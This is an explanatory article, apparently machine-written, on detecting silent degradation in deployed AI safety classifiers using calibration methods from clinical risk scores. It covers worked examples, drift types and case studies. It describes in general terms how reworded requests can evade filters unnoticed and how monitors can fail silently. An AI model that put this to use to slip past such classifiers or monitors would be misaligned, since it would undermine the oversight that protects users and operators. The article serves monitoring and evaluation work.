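# Detecting silent degradation in deployed AI safety classifiers with calibration methods from clinical medicine

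## Risk scores in hospitals and safety filters in AI systems

A clinical risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a patient is to have, or soon develop, some condition. A statistical model computes it from facts in the medical record, such as age, heart rate and blood results. The hospital picks a threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, the records software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order a test or begin treatment. Hospitals use these scores to get early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to identify patients who are likely to return within a month of going home.

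Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents filter their inputs and outputs in much the same way. A second model, usually a much smaller one, scores each request or answer for signs of harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses, passes the request to a weaker model or stores the exchange for a person to review. Broadly, a safety classifier is any model whose score decides whether an AI system blocks, flags or reroutes an input or an output. On the ward and in the chatbot, the rule is to act if s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the score of case x and τ is the threshold. The main difference at this stage is that a clinician can look at the patient and overrule the alarm, whereas an AI system usually acts on the score by itself, in the middle of a conversation.

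Both kinds of model can lose accuracy after they go into service, because patients and requests change while the model stays as it was.

### Kinds of safety classifier

A misuse classifier screens for requests or answers that would help someone do harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Legitimate work often involves similar requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help defending against one, and both look somewhat like ordinary programming questions.

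A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually under a broad content policy. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe how most guard models work. The model receives the user's prompt, with or without the response, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category of harm after "unsafe". If the model's internal scores for "safe" and "unsafe" are a and b, the probability of "unsafe" is exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

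A reward model scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. It often has no threshold and raises no alarm. A fault in its scores shows up, if at all, in the behavior of the model trained on them.

Some classifiers take their input from inside the language model they protect. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a harm score from these numbers. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations.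 In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion.

### What the companies run in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are the clearest public case. Classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the areas they cover: offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by harvesting its output, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. When a classifier flags a request, the system by default sends it to a weaker model, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry or Opus 4.8 for hacking, and tells the user it has switched. The classifiers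 also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. The newest version, Fable 5.2, also has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos is the same underlying model, which Anthropic reserves for organizations that apply for access.

Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in which it sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June.

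Cunningham and colleagues report a far lower figure for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. From December 2025 to January 2026, they ran their classifiers on the model's real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live requests without acting on them. A probe scored all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For those cases, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. It flagged 0.05% of all requests. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but Anthropic deliberately chose broader flagging for the more capable model.

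Other developers use similar designs. OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release describes layers of protection: training the model to refuse, safety classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact. OpenAI had added classifiers on activations earlier, with GPT-5.6. Research by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed probes that now guard user-facing versions of Gemini against cyber misuse. They also studied a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe's score is used alone when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between.

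Newer monitors track the AI system's own behavior. OpenAI runs what it calls misalignment monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its external deployment, which takes significant computing power. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of the company's production monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The motive is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors of written output can catch less.

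### One filter in numbers

The usual measures of accuracy are easier to define with an example. A hypothetical misuse classifier screens 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 700 are harmful. It flags 1,000 requests, including 600 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 100 harmful requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,900 | 999,000 |
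| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate of 0.1% is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse that share of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that researchers use for testing. The figure of 700 is purely an assumption.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases, here 700 in a million, or 0.07%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 600 of 700, or 86%. Positive predictive value, which they call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags by mistake, here 400 of 999,300, or 0.04%. Even at that rate, 40% of the flags are wrong, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than 1,400 to one.

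Positive predictive value therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. If the number of harmful requests halved to 350, the same classifier would catch 300 of them and still flag about 400 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value would drop from 60% to 43%. On a hospital ward where 7% of patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a positive predictive value above 99%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless at the original low base rate, where the hypothetical classifier scores 99.95% and one that never flagged anything would score 99.93%.

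Discrimination is how well the scores rank true cases above non-cases, regardless of the threshold. Statisticians usually express it as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table does not determine the invented classifier's AUC because it contains only decisions, not scores. If the ranking within the flagged and unflagged groups were no better than chance, the AUC would be about 0.93.

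When true cases are rare, a classifier can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 0.04% to 1% while sensitivity stayed at 86%. Under the same assumption, the AUC would fall only from 0.928 to 0.924, but the classifier would flag nearly 10,000 harmless requests a day and its positive predictive value would be about 6%. An operator also cannot tell from any of these measures whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm. That depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

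### Why a filter can get worse without anyone noticing

Reviewers who read the 1,000 flagged requests will learn that 600 were harmful. The operator never sees the 100 harmful requests that the filter missed, because they make up only about one in 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged requests and nothing in the system marks them as different. From the reviewed flags alone, the operator can calculate the filter's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. Hospitals can usually find misses more easily, because a patient whom the sepsis score missed still falls ill, often in the same building, and the chart records it.

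Suppose that by month nine a new way of wording harmful requests has spread, adding 300 harmful requests a day that the classifier scores low. The classifier still flags 1,000 requests and reviewers still find 600 of them harmful, so every figure the operator gets from the flags is unchanged. But misses have risen from 100 to 400, and sensitivity has fallen from 86% to 60%. This is silent degradation, a loss of accuracy or calibration that produces no error message and no visible change in normal operation.

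Even a visible change can be hard to interpret. Suppose flags fall to 700 a day, of which 300 are harmful. Half of the misusers may have given up, leaving 350 harmful requests a day and the classifier's sensitivity unchanged. The same flags would also result if all 700 harmful requests were still arriving but 300 that the classifier used to catch were now worded to evade it, in which case sensitivity would have halved to 43%.

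Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive, which are the verified answers to whether each case was harmful. In production, labels seldom arrive in real time, so a periodic offline test may find the problem only after days or weeks. It could take longer, because the test must also contain the new kind of request. Leong also found that monitors built on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can fail to return a score at all. With output capped at 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit before giving any score in 100 out of 100 trials. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would keep running with no sign that the monitor had failed.

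The feedback that does reach a company is more often about false alarms than misses. Users complain when a filter blocks legitimate work, and Anthropic invites them to. People whose harmful requests got through have no reason to report it, so companies learn of misses mostly from researchers who look for them, one technique at a time. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic judged that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, but trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in everyday coding.

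Pressure to reduce false alarms then leads to changes whose effect on misses is hard to see. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it that August, and in its tests the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A drop of that size could come from fewer false alarms, more misses or both, and a count of flags can't distinguish between them. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, which makes fewer false alarms the more likely explanation.

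Developers do test sensitivity before release, using requests that people or other models wrote for the purpose, so they know which ones are harmful. But the result goes out of date quickly. Ordinary traffic differs from test data even on the first day: one of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.038% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so a filter could weaken if customers began pasting in longer documents. Attackers also learn new methods. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers held up well in testing until Cunningham and colleagues found two new classes of attack.

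The system under test changes as well. Within five months of Fable 5's release, Anthropic had replaced its cybersecurity classifier, rewritten its biology classifier and released two successor models. It had also changed which requests it permits. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Fable 5's classifiers treated such searches as ambiguous and blocked them. A sensitivity figure from June would therefore describe a different classifier from the current one, judged by a different definition of harm.

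Companies continue to attack their own filters after release, which helps indicate how hard the filters are to break. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers recruited by Cunningham and colleagues found one serious vulnerability in the system built for Sonnet 4.5. This testing does not measure sensitivity, the share of harmful requests in real traffic that the filter catches, and cannot show whether that share is lower in month nine than in month one.

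Epidemiologists have dealt for decades with risk scores that become less accurate over time. They check calibration against patient outcomes, watch for calibration drift (a change over time in the relation between a fixed model's predictions and the outcomes), and adjust or replace the model when they find drift. One of their public failures was the Epic sepsis score, a widely installed model that did much worse in outside tests than its maker had reported. Their methods mostly assume that the outcome eventually becomes known and that patients are not trying to fool the score. It is unclear how much of this practice still works for safety classifiers, because the outcome is rarely known and some users try to avoid detection.

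## What calibration means and how it is measured

A score is calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases given probability p. For example, one in ten patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 10% should develop sepsis. The definition applies to groups, since a single patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, and neither result proves a prediction of 10% wrong. Formally, P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p for every value p of the score S, where Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For a misuse classifier, Y = 1 means that the request was harmful. For a reward model, the probability is that people would prefer one answer over another.

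A score can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. For example, a score that puts patients in exactly the right order but doubles every risk would give 10% to people with a 5% chance of sepsis and 60% to people with a 30% chance. Its AUC would be as high as that of the correct probabilities, because the AUC depends only on order. But a hospital that treats everyone scoring above 20% would treat some people whose real risk is barely above 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then score below 1%.

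Conversely, a score can be calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat. If 7% of the patients on a ward develop sepsis and every patient is given that base rate as a score, the score is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated.

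### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians use the word "calibration" in several senses. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged these senses in four levels, each stricter than the last.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the base rate, so a model can satisfy it even if some patients' predicted risks are far too high and others' are far too low. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions have the right spread, so that on average they are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The calibration intercept and slope are enough to check it. It is weak because these two numbers can't describe a curved relation between predicted and observed risk, and because an ordinary logistic regression always satisfies it on its own training data, even if the model leaves out something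 important.

Moderate calibration, the definition given at the start, requires that for every p, a share p of the cases scored p are true cases. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs. Suppose a misuse classifier gives a score of 0.3 to every request in a batch, half in English and half in other languages. If 10% of the English requests and 50% of the others are harmful, then 30% of the batch is harmful and the score is moderately calibrated. It is not strongly calibrated, because it overstates the risk of the English requests and understates the risk of the others.

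Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian, for several reasons. The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including every nonlinear effect and interaction between inputs, and nobody knows that form. Models fitted to limited data tend to make predictions that are too extreme. Blood tests and scans contain measurement error, which can differ between hospitals. Strong calibration would also be impossible to verify in practice. In one of their simulations, four inputs with three possible values each gave 81 combinations, and with 100 patients many combinations contained a single person, whose observed rate could only be 0% or 100%. The results came close to perfect only with 10 million patients to build the model and another 10 million to test it. The problem is worse for a classifier that reads free text, because almost every request is unique.

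Moderate calibration is a more sensible goal. It guarantees that the net benefit of acting on a score is at least as high as that of treating everyone or treating no one, which weak calibration does not guarantee. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive, all divided by the number of patients.

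### The clinical measures on one table

To illustrate the measures, suppose a hospital uses a score to sort 1,000 patients into four risk groups and later counts who fell ill.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 56 | 80 | 14.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 50 | 33.3% |
| 80% | 90 | 72 | 45 | 50.0% |
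| All | 1,000 | 243 | 215 | 21.5% |

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) measures mean calibration. It divides the number of true cases by the sum of the predicted probabilities, Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ, which here is 215 / 243 = 0.88. The score predicts too many cases if the ratio is below 1 and too few if it is above 1.

The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the scale of log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and logit(p) is their natural logarithm. The analyst fits

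logit(P(y = 1)) = a + logit(p)

to the outcomes and finds the single number a that makes the total come out right. Zero is ideal, a negative value means that predictions are too high on average, and a positive value means that they are too low. In the example a is −0.22, so multiplying all the predicted odds by e^−0.22, or 0.80, would bring the expected total down to 215. It would also push the lowest group from 10% to about 8%, further from the 14.3% who fell ill. The total was too high, but the error wasn't the same everywhere.

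The slope captures this. The statistician David Cox published the underlying regression in 1958:

logit(P(y = 1)) = a + b · logit(p)

Here the analyst estimates both a and b, and b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. In the example, b is 0.5 and a is −0.69, and the fit is exact. A prediction of 80% has a logit of 1.39, and −0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 is 0, the logit of 50%, which is the share that fell ill. The a in this second equation differs from the calibration intercept, which analysts by convention estimate with b fixed at 1.

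Researchers still use Cox's method. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a 2026 study of deaths in Ontario, reports his slope and intercept for models built with modern machine learning. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model of blocked heart arteries that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions were too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to build the model (31%), so comparing base rates alone would have suggested that the predictions were too low.

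A score can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be miscalibrated at some levels of risk, so statisticians also draw a calibration curve. The curve plots the observed share of true cases against the predicted risk, and for a moderately calibrated score it lies on the diagonal. Few patients have exactly the same prediction, so a smoothing method estimates the observed share at each point from patients with similar predictions. In the example, the curve is above the diagonal at a predicted risk of 10%, crosses it at 20% and is 30 percentage points below it at 80%.

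The integrated calibration index is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, (1/N) Σ|pᵢ − oᵢ|, where N is the number of cases and oᵢ is the height of the curve at pᵢ. If the curve passes through the four observed shares, the index is (24 + 0 + 25 + 27) / 1,000 = 0.076, an average error of 7.6 percentage points.

A calibration curve needs more data than the simpler measures. The 2016 hierarchy paper recommends at least 100 true cases and 100 non-cases for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a curve. Hospitals can often collect that many, but at a base rate of 0.07%, as in the hypothetical misuse classifier described earlier, a random sample would need about 286,000 labelled requests to include 200 harmful ones.

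### Machine learning's expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually report a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by predicted probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (N_g / N) · |p̄_g − ȳ_g|

where N_g is the number of cases in bin g, p̄_g their average prediction and ȳ_g their observed share of true cases. With one bin for each row of the table, the ECE is 0.076, the same as the smoothed index.

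For the same patients and predictions, the ECE can change depending on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the analyst uses two bins divided at 0.5, which leaves the 150 patients with a prediction of exactly 50% on the boundary. Putting them in the upper bin leaves the ECE at 0.076. It drops to 0.028 if they go in the lower bin, because the errors in that bin then almost cancel, with 171 expected cases and 170 observed.

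Chance has the opposite effect and inflates ECE, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 20 cases with a true risk of 30%, the observed share will miss 30% by about 8 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 2,000 cases, the average miss is below 1 point. ECE therefore tends to fall as the sample grows even if calibration stays the same, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a defect. A company that checked 500 cases one month and 5,000 the next could report an improvement when calibration had not changed.

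Cancellation lowers the binned ECE and noise raises it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, as *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows. Smoothing doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can reliably estimate the true error from finite data without assumptions about the shape of the curve. Smoothing assumes that patients with similar predictions have similar risks, which is plausible in medicine but less obviously safe for a text classifier, where a particular kind of attack may cluster at a particular score.

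ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. A score that gives everyone 10% when 17.6% fall ill has an ECE of 0.076, and so does one that gives everyone 17.6% when 10% fall ill. Yet underestimating risk leads to missed patients, while overestimating it leads to needless treatment. The integrated calibration index (ICI) has the same limitation. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women and found an ECE of 0.091 and an ICI of 0.094. Neither value shows whether the predicted risks were too high or too low. The O:E of 1.23 and intercept of 0.81 showed that they were too low, and the slope of 0.93 showed that their spread was about right.

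ECE's most serious weakness for safety classifiers appears at low base rates. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that crowded bins get nearly all the weight in ECE. In a misuse classifier's traffic, the crowded bin holds the hundreds of thousands of harmless requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets, that any model would score near zero. If 700 requests in a million are harmful, a broken filter that gives every request a score of 0 has an ECE of 0.0007. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.017, about 24 times as high, even after the researchers had corrected its probabilities on the same patients.

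The same dilution can hide a classifier's failure. Suppose the hypothetical misuse classifier gives 0.6 to each of the 1,000 requests it flags and 0.0001 to each of the other 999,000. In month one, 600 of the flagged requests and 100 of the others are harmful, so the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. By month nine, the new wording described earlier has raised the number of harmful unflagged requests from 100 to 400. The measures change as follows when calculated with the true status of every request.

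| Measure | Month one | Month nine |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.86 |

An ECE of 0.0003 would be considered excellent in almost any publication, yet the observed-to-expected ratio shows 43% more harmful requests than the scores predict. Bins with equal numbers of cases are often less biased than bins of equal width, but they would not help much here. With ten bins, the 1,000 flagged requests would make up only 1% of the 100,000 requests in the top bin. The clinical measures do better because they either compare the number of harmful requests with the number expected or use log-odds, where the difference between one in 10,000 and four in 10,000 is large. They still require knowing about the harmful requests the classifier missed, because the ratio stays at exactly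 1 when it is calculated from the flagged requests alone.

### Does a filter with a fixed threshold need calibration?

A filter arguably needs only a good ranking, since halving every score along with the threshold τ would leave every decision the same. Developers can also choose τ to meet a target refusal rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did on WildChat. This works whether or not a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm.

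The ADNEX study supports part of this objection. The researchers looked for the threshold that minimized weighted error, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. The best threshold was 0.06 for the original scores and 0.15 for the corrected ones, and both gave the same weighted error. A threshold tuned on known outcomes can therefore compensate for a calibration error, but only for the population that supplied the outcomes, and only while the relation between scores and risk stays the same.

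Doctors more often choose a threshold by treating the score as a real probability. A doctor who operates on every tumor with at least a 10% chance of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, 578 of the 894 women qualified for major surgery under the original ADNEX scores, and about 696 qualified under the corrected scores, which rank the women in the same order. The correction caught 13 more cancers but added 105 unnecessary operations, or about eight for each additional cancer. That is just within the limit of nine, so the original error did little harm overall.

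Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two British risk scores for heart disease and stroke, using data on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Judged only by AUC, which measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, NICE Framingham would have seemed slightly better despite its overestimates.

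A filter's threshold, τ, also depends on an assumption about what scores mean, even when a developer sets it by counting. The developer has used test data from a particular time to judge that requests just above τ are dangerous enough to block and requests just below it are not. If a new style of writing lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but fewer harmful requests would exceed τ. When scores are combined, as Cunningham and colleagues did with a probe and a larger classifier, the ranking can change too. If one score became more extreme over time, it would have more weight in the total, which could change the combined ranking even though each model still ranked requests exactly as before.

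## How calibration drifts after deployment

Calibration drift occurs when P(Y = 1 | S = p), the share of true cases among those with score p, equals p at deployment but not a few years later. The model still computes the same score from the same inputs, but the patients or requests, the definition of the outcome, or the data reaching the model have changed.

The general term in machine learning is dataset shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. The features, X, are the model's inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results or the words of a request. Five causes account for most of the drift in clinical scores and safety classifiers. The table shows their typical effects on a model that starts with a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

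| What changes | Intercept | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Moves by the change in log-odds | Stays at 1 | Stays the same |
| Mix of cases | Stays at 0 if the model is right for every combination of inputs | Stays at 1 on the same condition | Rises if risks become more varied, falls if they become more alike |
| Relation between features and outcome | Moves if everyone's risk changes | Falls if features lose predictive value | Falls along with the slope |
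| Definition of the outcome | Falls if the definition narrows, rises if it widens | Can move either way | Can move either way |
| Software or coding upstream | Can move either way | Usually falls | Usually falls |

Several of these changes often happen together, so real data seldom match one row exactly.

### A changed base rate

In the simplest case, true cases become more or less common, but they look the same as before and so do non-cases. In symbols, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with features x is a true case are

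P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = (P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)) × π / (1 − π)

where π is the base rate. The ratio in parentheses depends only on what each class looks like, so it stays the same. Taking logarithms before and after the change and subtracting gives

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

Every prediction therefore needs the same shift on the log-odds scale, so only the intercept changes. The AUC stays the same because the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged. So do sensitivity and the false positive rate at any threshold, as van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

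The correction can be very large for a safety classifier. Suppose a developer tunes a guard model on a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful, so the base rate has odds of 1, and the model assigns a request a 0.9 probability of being harmful, or odds of 9. In the hypothetical traffic described earlier, 700 requests per million are harmful, so the base rate has odds of about 0.0007. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0007 = 0.0063, a probability of about 0.6%. A request would need a model score of 0.9993 to have an even chance of being harmful.

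Benchmarks of this kind are common. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses two image collections that are 38% and 43% unsafe. It also reweights them to lower rates, but the lowest, 5%, is still about 70 times the rate in the hypothetical traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a new guard model, uses a threshold that assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases and acknowledges that developers often don't know the real ratio.

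The 0.6% figure is only a starting point, because harmless requests in real traffic may not look like the harmless prompts in a benchmark. Some test sets are deliberately hard. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, and one detector flagged 46% of them. Ordinary traffic has far more requests about recipes and spreadsheets. If a harmless request in traffic were only a hundredth as likely to score 0.9 as a harmless benchmark prompt, a request with that score would have a 39% chance of being harmful.

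The correction also requires the old and new base rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation in which the new rate was estimated without labels. The estimates got worse as the model's calibration worsened, but correcting with them was still much better than not correcting at all.

Drift occurs if the base rate changes after deployment, as in the earlier example where harmful requests halved and the share of correct flags dropped from 60% to 43%. The gap between a benchmark and real traffic isn't drift, because it exists from the first day.

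US veterans' hospitals had a similar but smaller change. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to predict which patients would suddenly lose kidney function during their stay, and tested them on each of the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk.

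By the formula, that fall in the base rate multiplies the odds by 0.79 and turns a prediction of 20% into 16.5%. It should affect every well-calibrated model equally. But the overestimates kept growing for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimation to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly particular features predicted injury. The evidence for both links is that the trends occurred over the same nine years. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) again found stable discrimination and worsening calibration, this time in models of death within 30 days of admission.

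### A changed mix of cases

A hospital that opens a ward for elderly patients will see more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with given blood results may be at the same risk as before. If so, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays so after such a change, as long as the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. The AUC can still change, because patients who resemble each other are harder to rank.

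AUC can fall without any fault in the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe tests of 104 cardiovascular disease models on outside data, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from testing on more uniform groups. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends calculating the AUC that the new patients would produce if every prediction were correct. The difference between that figure and the observed AUC reflects errors in the model.

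Van Amsterdam's guarantee holds only if the model is right for every combination of inputs, which real models never are. In the earlier batch of requests that all score 0.3, 10% of the English requests and 50% of the others are harmful. If requests in other languages grow from half of the batch to 80%, the share of harmful requests rises from 30% to 42%. The risk within each language group is the same as before, but the score is now too low. Changes in case mix therefore do cause calibration drift in practice, because errors that used to cancel out no longer do.

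Sensitivity can also change with the mix of harmful requests. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of requests for malware and 50% of requests about pathogens. Its overall sensitivity is 86% if four in five harmful requests concern malware and the rest concern pathogens, but 59% if those proportions are reversed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related adjustment for language models, multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse each type of harmful request by how common that type is in WildChat.

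Guard models can behave very differently when the cases change. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested several on six collections of records of AI agents' actions, using the developers' released decision rules. On one collection, TraceSafe, every flag from Qwen3Guard-4B was correct, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmful records. Choosing a new threshold for each collection improved every guard model. The collections may also differ in base rate and in what they count as harmful, so the mix of cases is probably only part of the explanation.

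Van Amsterdam argues that when the mix of patients changes, the direction of cause and effect determines whether a model's AUC or its calibration is likely to change. A prognostic model predicts a future outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and diabetes. A new mix of patients has a different distribution of those causes, which changes the AUC but not the calibration. A diagnostic model infers a disease from its effects, such as a stroke from a brain scan. Its calibration changes because a different share of patients has the disease, while its AUC stays the same.

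He tested half of this prediction on a registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 tests of 342 models on outside data. Changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the registry had no calibration figures, so he could not test the other half.

A misuse classifier is closer to a diagnostic model, because the intention to do harm comes before the wording of the request. By this argument, a change in the amount of misuse should disturb the classifier's calibration but not its AUC, at least until misusers change how they write.

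### A changed relation between features and outcome

Sometimes the same features come to imply a different risk. EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying after heart surgery, is a well-documented case. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its developers built it in 1999 from data on 14,781 patients at 128 centers in eight European countries and added a logistic regression version in 2003.

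Hickey and colleagues (2013) checked the logistic EuroSCORE against 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. In-hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted almost three deaths for every one that occurred. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

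The average prediction rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients and doing more complex procedures. Operations consisting only of a coronary bypass fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. Meanwhile surgery and aftercare improved, so a patient with given features was less likely to die than the score predicted. A fall in the base rate alone would have lowered the average prediction slightly, because fewer patients would have had the features of those who die.

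Patient aging doesn't explain the drift either. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that among UK patients aged 70 to 79, the average EuroSCORE rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

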